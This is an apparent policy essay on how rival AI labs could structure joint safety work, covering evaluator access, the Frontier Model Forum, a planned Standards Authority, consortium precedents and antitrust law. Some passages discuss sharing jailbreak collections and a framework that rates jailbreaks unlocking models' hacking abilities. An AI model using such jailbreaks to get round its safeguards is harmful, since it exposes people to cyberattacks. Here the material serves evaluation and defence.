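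OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, which might reveal what they had failed to ask about. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

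These arrangements reverse the usual argument for equity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. An evaluator with a large stake would lose money by reporting a dangerous fault, so shares that discourage it from leaking would also make it less candid. A competing lab has the opposite conflict, since it might gain from a rival's bad report, and Anthropic seems very unlikely to give six OpenAI engineers the desks it gave METR.

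An evaluator that works for several labs can still carry secrets between them. METR assessed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot and wrote a private report for each company, according to its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and uses codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). Attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, but the key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

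### What the controls don't settle

An AI lab can log every query a partner sends to its model and can close the partner's account within hours. When researchers can do their work through an interface, logging and account closure replace much of the monitoring and enforcement that firms otherwise seek from shared ownership. Like a joint board, these controls don't cover what the partner does in its own laboratory.

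Technical access controls also don't make either partner work hard. The tested lab can count its partner's questions, but it can't tell whether the partner has held back its best tests. The tester can't easily tell whether the lab has supplied its most capable model. If each lab tests the other, the benefits are easier to share fairly, because each learns about faults in its own models in return for its work. If the two develop a new monitoring method, they still need a contract that settles who may use and publish it.

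The power to cut off access also creates a hold-up problem. Suppose OpenAI spends $3 million on tools for studying Anthropic's unreleased models that are useless for anything else. Anthropic could threaten to end the access unless OpenAI dropped an embarrassing finding. A fixed term and a notice period would help. Giving each lab access to the other's models would also help, since each would lose something by cutting the other off, at least until one pulled far ahead.

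A jointly owned safety company wouldn't by itself stop Anthropic from switching off the connection to Claude. Its board could give orders to its own researchers, but Anthropic would still own the model. To prevent a shutoff, Anthropic would have to give the company a binding right to use the model, or place a copy in an enclave and let a neutral agent hold the keys. A lab might agree to this for a model it has already released, but would be much more reluctant for one its competitors haven't seen.

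## Which parts of shared safety work expose a lab to its rivals

Some shared safety tasks expose a lab to its rivals far more than others do. A lab that won't give rivals access to an unreleased model may still be willing to tell them about a jailbreak it recently found. The labs therefore probably need more than one structure for their shared work.

### Methods that labs want their rivals to use

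The laser firm loses sales if the chip firm uses its know-how in a competing product. But an AI lab often gains when a rival uses its safety methods, because a serious accident at one lab could bring new restrictions for all of them. Suppose an accident at OpenAI would cost Anthropic $2 billion, and a method Anthropic developed would cut the chance of one by one percentage point. Anthropic would gain $20 million on average by giving OpenAI the method.

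The labs then have less reason to worry about leakage and more reason to worry about free-riding. If five labs would each gain $20 million from a method that costs $60 million to develop, none of them will pay for it alone, even though it is worth $100 million to them together. A contract can solve this if the labs contribute money, since a missing payment is easy to notice, but it works less well if they contribute researchers.

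Many safety methods also make models more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They developed it partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used the approach to train ChatGPT. If sharing a safety method brought Anthropic $20 million in benefits but improved OpenAI's products enough to cost Anthropic $50 million in profit, Anthropic would be $30 million worse off.

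Even a test that doesn't improve any model can reveal what a lab's models can do. A model's score on questions about biological weapons shows how capable it is in biology, and a lab that suddenly proposes a new kind of hacking test may have a model that can pass it.

Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another, transfers the other model's capabilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A developer that distills a rival's model will therefore still lack the rival's safeguards unless the rival shares them.

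### Seven tasks

The ratings in this table are judgements, based on the hazards that the theory treats as important:

| Task | What a rival could take | Is shirking visible? | Specific investment | Daily coordination | Predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and threats | little; mostly flaws the lab will soon fix | no | low | low, except in emergencies | contract |
| Setting test standards | little; hints of what models can do | mostly | low | low | association with a small staff |
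| Accrediting auditors | almost nothing | yes | low | low | independent body |
| Testing each other's models | some; answers to train on | partly | low to medium | medium, for a few weeks | contract with access controls |
| Publishing methods | whatever the lab publishes | no | none | none | no alliance needed |
| Joint research on unreleased models | a great deal; plans and training methods | no | medium to high | high | joint venture, or no project |
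| Common laboratory with its own computing power | depends on what the labs bring | money yes, effort no | medium | high | jointly owned or controlled company |

The main problem with incident reports is that a lab can withhold them without anyone outside knowing, including the board of a joint company. A legal duty to report, or an auditor with access to the lab's records, would do more than a joint company to prevent this. Disclosure is a smaller problem. A rival that hears about a flaw might mention it to customers, but the information loses its value once the lab has fixed the flaw.

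When labs write test standards together, everyone can read the drafts and see who is doing the work. But each lab has reason to argue for tests that its own models pass. The labs can limit this with voting rules and outside members, neither of which requires them to own shares. Accreditation has a similar conflict because the labs would be choosing their own examiners, and owning the accrediting body would make the conflict worse.

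A lab that publishes its methods decides alone what to reveal, and outsiders don't know what it has left out. It can also share material with only a limited audience. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that Meserole directs, have outlined three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private.

Joint research on unreleased models has almost every feature that the theory associates with a joint venture. The labs can't specify the work in advance or easily check each other's effort, and a tool built to study one model may be useless when the developer replaces that model six months later. But Oxley and Sampson found that direct competitors tend to narrow their projects instead of forming a joint venture, so the labs are more likely to avoid this work or let a neutral organisation do it separately inside each lab.

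A joint laboratory needs someone to own the chips, employ the staff and sign the lease, even if every partner is honest. The chips are less specific to the laboratory than they look, because other AI companies would rent them, but the staff's tools would be harder to sell. How much the partners reveal to each other depends on the research. If the laboratory trained its own models or used ones that anyone can download, the partners could fund it without sharing their secrets. They would then need a company mainly to coordinate the work, and much less to protect themselves from each other.

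### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Forum already handles several of the tasks near the top of the table. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a nonprofit with one board seat for each member. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, far too little to run a laboratory.

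In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, after about a year in which the Forum worked out its scope with their experts and lawyers. The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into a lab's systems or manipulate its models
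- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or hacking

Capabilities are the most sensitive of the three, because a lab that warns others about what its model can do also tells them how far ahead it is.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. One of them lets a lab create training data to fix known safety gaps in its models. The limit is hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab also used the same data to improve its model in other ways. A commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the agreement isn't public, so it is unclear what happens to a member that breaks it.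 The same commenter thought private channels could still make labs more willing to share sensitive research, because their lawyers and press officers would worry less about them than about publication.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and can't know what members have held back. It plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the group. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law.

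The Frontier Model Forum also sets standards, and its work on rating jailbreaks does not require a lab to show its rivals a model. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a shared way to rate jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum will test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

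The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also created a $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test by the group SecureBio on practical problems in virus research. Any lab can use the test on its own models. Paying outsiders avoids most of the hazards, because the labs reveal nothing to each other and can easily see who has paid. But $12 million over several years is small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the fund is weak evidence of how they would share a large cost.

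The Forum's structure fits the prediction that labs will use a contract and a small association for tasks that expose little to their rivals. But the same structure would also suit companies that had no fear of leaks and only wanted a place to meet.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision.

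That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a federal version. But the White House dropped a draft executive order after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI oversight, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account in the Chinese financial press. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

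In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. Most of these tasks are in the first three rows of the table, and an association could handle them without learning many secrets.

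The companies haven't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up. To run tests, the Authority would need its own technical staff and computing power, and access to unreleased models from several competitors. Hassabis wrote that the money would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

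An Authority that tested models would therefore be much like the common laboratory in the last row. It would still expose the labs less than joint research would, because only its staff, not rival labs, would see each lab's models. But a tester who later took a job at Google would know a good deal about Anthropic's next model, so the labs would want limits on where testers could work afterwards.

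Advisers could also have conflicts of interest. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the group hadn't approached everyone on the list. METR is an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, so Barnes would have to stay out of that decision.

### A cartel or a standard?

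The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and objects that they would write the rules for everyone else. *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, cites analysts who think compliance costs could become another barrier for small labs. If certification cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, fear they will have little say in the standards.

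The plan answers part of this objection. The Authority would examine only models above some level of capability, and the working group expects to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round. A small company with a weak model would pay nothing. But the Authority would set the threshold, so its founders could lower it when a cheaper competitor began to catch up. Canadian investigators suspected something similar about the oil companies' "ante". A test for dangerous capabilities is useful, but the labs would be more convincing if outsiders chose the threshold.

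The founders can also fairly say that they asked for federal oversight first. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, goes further and argues that independent standards and audits are better than a regulator controlled by the White House. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, uses the example of finance to argue the opposite, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

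The comparison with finance is weakest on enforcement. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Nobody has to join the Authority, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified. Suppose a lab could earn $100 million by releasing a model two weeks early without the required test. Unless members had posted a bond, the Authority could threaten only the lab's reputation. Large customers or insurers could add to the penalty by refusing to deal with labs that lack certification, but none has publicly promised to.

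### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made a separate set of voluntary commitments to the government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will also form internal safety teams by then and have minimum standards for their safety controls a month later.

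An auditor can help with the problem that incident sharing leaves open by searching Anthropic's records for incidents that Anthropic never mentioned to the others. Google needn't see those records. The accord also covers Meta and Nvidia, which aren't founders of the Authority. It doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, although both belong to the Forum.

The safeguard is still weak. Each lab hires its own auditor, which may hesitate to upset a client that can replace it. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulation. The labs are due to hire these auditors before the Authority exists to certify them, so for now each lab will judge whether its own auditor is qualified.

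## Legal forms for a safety research body that several labs own or control

Labs can share incident reports without setting up an office, and their auditors already work for separate firms. If they want a common laboratory, they have to decide who will employ its researchers and own their discoveries. One lab could do both under a contract with the others, or the labs could create a new body to do so. The choice of legal form matters most when a member wants to leave or the others catch it cheating.

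### Control, profit and exit

The table shows how the main forms usually work, though founders can change many of the details in their agreements. The first five forms are American.

| Form | Who controls it | Who may take profit | Who owns the results | How a member leaves | Who gets the remaining assets at dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium contract | the labs, often through a committee | each lab, from its own use of the results | the labs, as the contract divides them | gives notice | usually nothing to divide |
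| Limited liability company | members, or a manager they appoint | members | the company | as the operating agreement allows | members, after creditors |
| Stock or public benefit corporation | a board that shareholders elect | shareholders | the company | sells its shares | shareholders, after creditors |
| Charitable nonprofit | a board, which members may appoint | nobody | the nonprofit, for public benefit | resigns, without payment | another charity or a public purpose |
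| Trade association | a board of members' representatives | nobody | the association | resigns, usually without a refund | whoever the bylaws name, within tax rules |
| European Economic Interest Grouping | members jointly | members | the grouping | with the others' consent, or as the contract allows | members, after creditors |
| Government-chartered body | whoever the statute names | usually nobody | depends on the statute | may need a change in the law | the legislature decides |

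The limited liability company is the most flexible of these forms. The labs could take one vote each but divide the costs by revenue, or let outside scientists veto what the research body publishes. Delaware law doesn't let a member resign before the company dissolves unless the operating agreement allows it, so the labs would need to write their buyout clauses at the start.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated public purpose. If the labs owned all the shares, only they could enforce a duty that is supposed to protect everyone else, which weakens the form's apparent advantage for safety work. The labs would also receive whatever was left at dissolution.

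A nonprofit has members or directors but no owners, so the labs cannot use equity as a hostage. Suppose five labs each put in $100 million. In a company that keeps its value, each lab's share is worth $100 million, and the agreement could force a lab that misuses another's secrets to sell its share at a steep discount. In a nonprofit, each lab loses its $100 million as soon as it pays, whether or not it cheats later. The share *s* in the earlier condition for cooperating, *sV + H ≥ g*, is then zero, so *H*, the other things a cheating lab would lose, must alone be at least *g*. *H* might include expulsion if members see the results before anyone else, but not if the nonprofit publishes everything.

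This is a smaller loss than it seems, because a laboratory that sells nothing earns no profits for its owners. The labs could also post bonds, which a nonprofit can hold as easily as a company can.

American tax law also requires a charity's research to serve the public, and a charity that kept its results for its sponsors could lose its tax exemption. A charity therefore suits research on methods that the labs want everyone to use, but not private work on their unreleased models. A trade association may serve its members' common interests, but not the particular needs of a single member.

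The European grouping is an odd fit for large companies. It can't employ more than 500 people, and its members must come from at least two EU countries, so American labs would join through European subsidiaries. Each member is liable for all of the grouping's debts, which gives every lab a strong reason to watch the budget but no particular reason to protect the others' secrets.

A legislature can make membership compulsory, which no private founder can do. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Audit firms must register with the board to take on these clients. A similar body for AI wouldn't need its members to put up something they would forfeit by leaving.

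### Two consortia in Texas

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a for-profit company owned by its members. American computer and chip makers founded it in 1982 in response to Japan's research programmes, and it settled in Austin under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency.

MCC limited leakage by dividing its work into programmes, such as software and chip packaging. Each member paid for the programmes it wanted and didn't see the work of the others. MCC owned the results, and the members that had funded a programme had exclusive use of its results for three years before others could buy a licence. Because rights depended on funding, a member that dropped a programme had no claim on what the programme produced afterwards.

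MCC's founders expected members to lend most of the researchers. Inman thought many of the candidates weren't good enough and hired most of the staff from outside. This probably kept members' secrets safer, since fewer people at MCC knew any. But few researchers then went back to a member company with what they had learned, and MCC struggled to get members to use its results. Several members left in the late 1980s, and the board voted to dissolve the company in 2000.

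SEMATECH, a nonprofit consortium that 14 American chip makers founded in 1987, also settled in Austin but relied much more on borrowed staff. In the early 1990s, about 220 of its 400 technical employees were on loan from member companies for six to 30 months. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and the US Defense Department added about $100 million a year until 1996.

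SEMATECH originally planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes jointly. Its members were unwilling to share their best processes, and it soon moved to improving the machines they all bought from American suppliers. This narrower focus was also useful because a better machine helped every member and revealed little about any of them. Competitors in Oxley and Sampson's study narrowed their work too.

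But the new agenda suited some members better than others. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed a year later. LSI Logic complained that it was no longer getting the process technology it had joined for. Because members paid annually and owned no shares, they could leave without anyone having to value their stakes, and SEMATECH carried on with the other 11.

In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by a combined $300 million or so a year. They took this as a sign that sharing had reduced duplicated work. Because members chose to join, self-selection may bias the comparison with other chip makers. Still, a shared safety laboratory could also lead labs to spend less on their own safety research, which outsiders may not want.

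Public money can also make a venture more stable. For *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, Dyer and Powell interviewed participants in 18 research ventures with uses in the car industry. A federal programme paid about half the cost of each. Participants said the grants won more commitment from senior managers and kept projects from being constantly re-evaluated, but also made it harder for companies to change direction. Applying for the grants also helped, because it forced the partners to plan.

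According to the same interviews, ventures between direct competitors did worse, as did those with more than eight members or high staff turnover. Partners that had worked together before did better. Dyer and Powell relied on what participants told them about a small number of projects and consider their findings suggestive. They also allow that ventures between competitors may go either very well or very badly. The frontier labs are few enough to keep a venture under eight members, but they are direct competitors and often hire each other's staff.

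### Telephone companies and nuclear operators

The owners of Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore, did not yet compete with each other. When AT&T broke up in 1984, seven regional telephone companies each took a seventh of the shares. Bellcore set technical standards for their networks, wrote software for them and gave the government a single contact for emergencies. It mostly used its own employees, many from the old Bell System, so it depended less on borrowed staff than SEMATECH did.

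Each owner had customers in its own region, so it lost little if another owner learned how it ran its network. All of them paid for core shared work, and each could choose whether to join other projects. Several also built their own laboratories for research they didn't want to share.

The companies became less comfortable with this arrangement as they prepared to enter each other's markets. In 1996 they agreed to sell all of Bellcore to SAIC, a technology contractor, and they completed the sale in 1997. Selling it jointly meant they didn't have to decide which owner should keep it. The sale also turned a shared laboratory into a supplier to any paying customer. AI labs might not accept that outcome for a body that knew the weaknesses of their models.

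The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest precedent in purpose. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. It is a nonprofit, so no operator owns a share. Its teams inspect each plant about every two years and include engineers on loan from other operators. These engineers are meant to take good practices back to their own companies, which would have counted as a leak in a chip consortium.

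INPO keeps its ratings of plants from the public, but the chief executives learn them at a closed meeting, where a bad rating is embarrassing. It also shares incident reports in confidence with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public-interest group sued to obtain some of these reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them secret. Operators would have had good reason to write less if they had expected their reports to become public.

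Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. An accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them, so each operator had something at stake in the others' conduct without owning shares. In our condition, this gives the members a large *H*. But the loss follows an accident rather than a breach of INPO's rules, so a careless operator might still gamble that no accident will happen. Insurance makes the penalty more direct, because the industry's insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. An operator can hardly resign from INPO while it still runs a reactor.

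Even so, INPO needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant kept running until 1987, when the commission learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and shut it down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left the following year. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without a regulator that could shut down a model. Nuclear operators also had few commercial secrets from each other, and most sold power in separate regions. So although INPO is good evidence that rivals' safety can be a hostage, it is weak evidence that AI labs would let each other's engineers inspect their work.

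### What competition law allows

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any harm. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually apply this more lenient rule to joint research.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made that treatment certain for research ventures. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Partners can also limit their damages by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement. A plaintiff who wins can then recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses. If a court found that a safety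 laboratory had caused customers to lose $200 million, its members would owe them $200 million rather than $600 million, before interest and legal costs.

Notification has limits. It covers only the conduct that the partners disclose, and the government can still ask a court to stop them. The agencies also publish the members' names and the venture's general aims, which might tell other competitors something. And the act leaves out several kinds of agreement altogether:

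- exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require
- most agreements on how members market their products
- limits on members' other research, unless the venture reasonably needs them to protect its results or the secrets that members bring

The last exclusion fits the economics of leakage well. Labs could keep a joint laboratory's staff off competing projects for a year if that were needed to stop them from taking a partner's methods to those projects, but the act wouldn't protect a promise to do less research.

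A contract qualifies as easily as a jointly owned company, so the act gives labs no reason to prefer a company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that notification will generally be unavailable for security work, because researchers who find an urgent flaw have no time to write a formal contract. That seems right for a conversation between two engineers, but a standing laboratory would have a written agreement anyway.

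Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on whether the agency would challenge a plan. Just Security notes that these often take months. That is too slow for dealing with a newly discovered flaw but tolerable for an organisation that takes a year to set up. A favourable reply doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

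Companies used to consult the two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors for general advice. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. According to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the agencies called the guidelines' methods outdated and told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases instead. This year the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) welcomed the inquiry and asked the agencies to cover AI safety, and the Mercatus Center asked for guidance on joint research and safety testing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

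Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. But lawyers may be overstating the danger. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

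A 2023 European Union regulation exempts many research agreements. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 percent when they sign. All of them must have full access to the final results, and the agreement may not stop any of them from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work ends. The largest labs together probably exceed 25 percent of some markets, and would then have to show that their agreement's benefits justify any harm to competition, which is possible but less certain. The International Center for Law & Economics has urged the American agencies to adopt a similar 25 percent threshold, which might exclude the same labs.

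### Joint research and agreements to slow down

The legal danger rises sharply once an agreement limits what a lab does outside the joint project. These are judgements about how American law would probably treat four agreements:

| Agreement | What it limits | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a safety test together | nothing outside the project | rule of reason; the research act applies |
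| Keep joint staff off competing projects for a year | other research, to prevent leaks | the research act applies if the limit is reasonably necessary |
| Release no model that fails the joint test | members' products | outside the act; uncertain |
| Train no larger model for six months | members' research and output | outside the act; could be illegal per se |

The last two tempt labs because each lab fears losing customers if it slows down alone. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals the same day. Altman added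 that OpenAI didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they don't object to a lab that slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation or an exemption.

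The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure could be a motive for an agreement, but the employees were asking the government to act. The executives' replies in September show that they liked Amodei's idea. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and supporting the same proposal in public isn't enough. If the labs signed a pact, the case against them would be much stronger, and good intentions might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

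Officials have shown little sympathy. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

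Some members of Congress are more willing. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In July, a bipartisan group of two senators and two House members introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would cover six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, theft of models by hostile states and AI that people can no longer control.

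Under the bill, companies could exchange information, software or staff to reduce one of these risks without telling anyone. To delay or limit a model together, they would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost solely to reduce the risk, and a court could still stop them if their plan was likely to increase the risks overall. A lab that received information would need internal controls on its use, which would protect against leakage as well as collusion.

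The department would have to keep the notices secret, which deserves more criticism than supporters give it. The research act, by contrast, requires the department to publish the names and aims of a joint venture. Under the proposal, customers would have no official way to learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product, and the public couldn't judge whether the stated danger was real. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes an unfixed flaw, but the department could publish the length of a delay and leave out the flaw. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal considers abuse highly unlikely given the bill's other safeguards.

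Antitrust experts seem to prefer guidance to legislation. In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. The most common answer was that the labs need no exemption but guidance would help. Several experts suggested review letters, and one warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not publish the experts' names or how many gave each answer, so the results don't measure what the profession as a whole thinks.

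One expert thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. Since 2004 the research act has given such organisations the same protection from triple damages if they follow open and balanced procedures. This protection doesn't cover the companies that write the standards, so a lab that voted for a rule in order to delay a rival could still owe three times the rival's losses.

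Labs that want a joint laboratory can therefore reduce their legal risk by keeping decisions about model releases out of its charter. The laboratory could develop a test and tell each lab how its own model did, and each lab would decide alone whether to delay its release. A lab that fears losing customers during a delay could ask the government to make the test mandatory for all labs.
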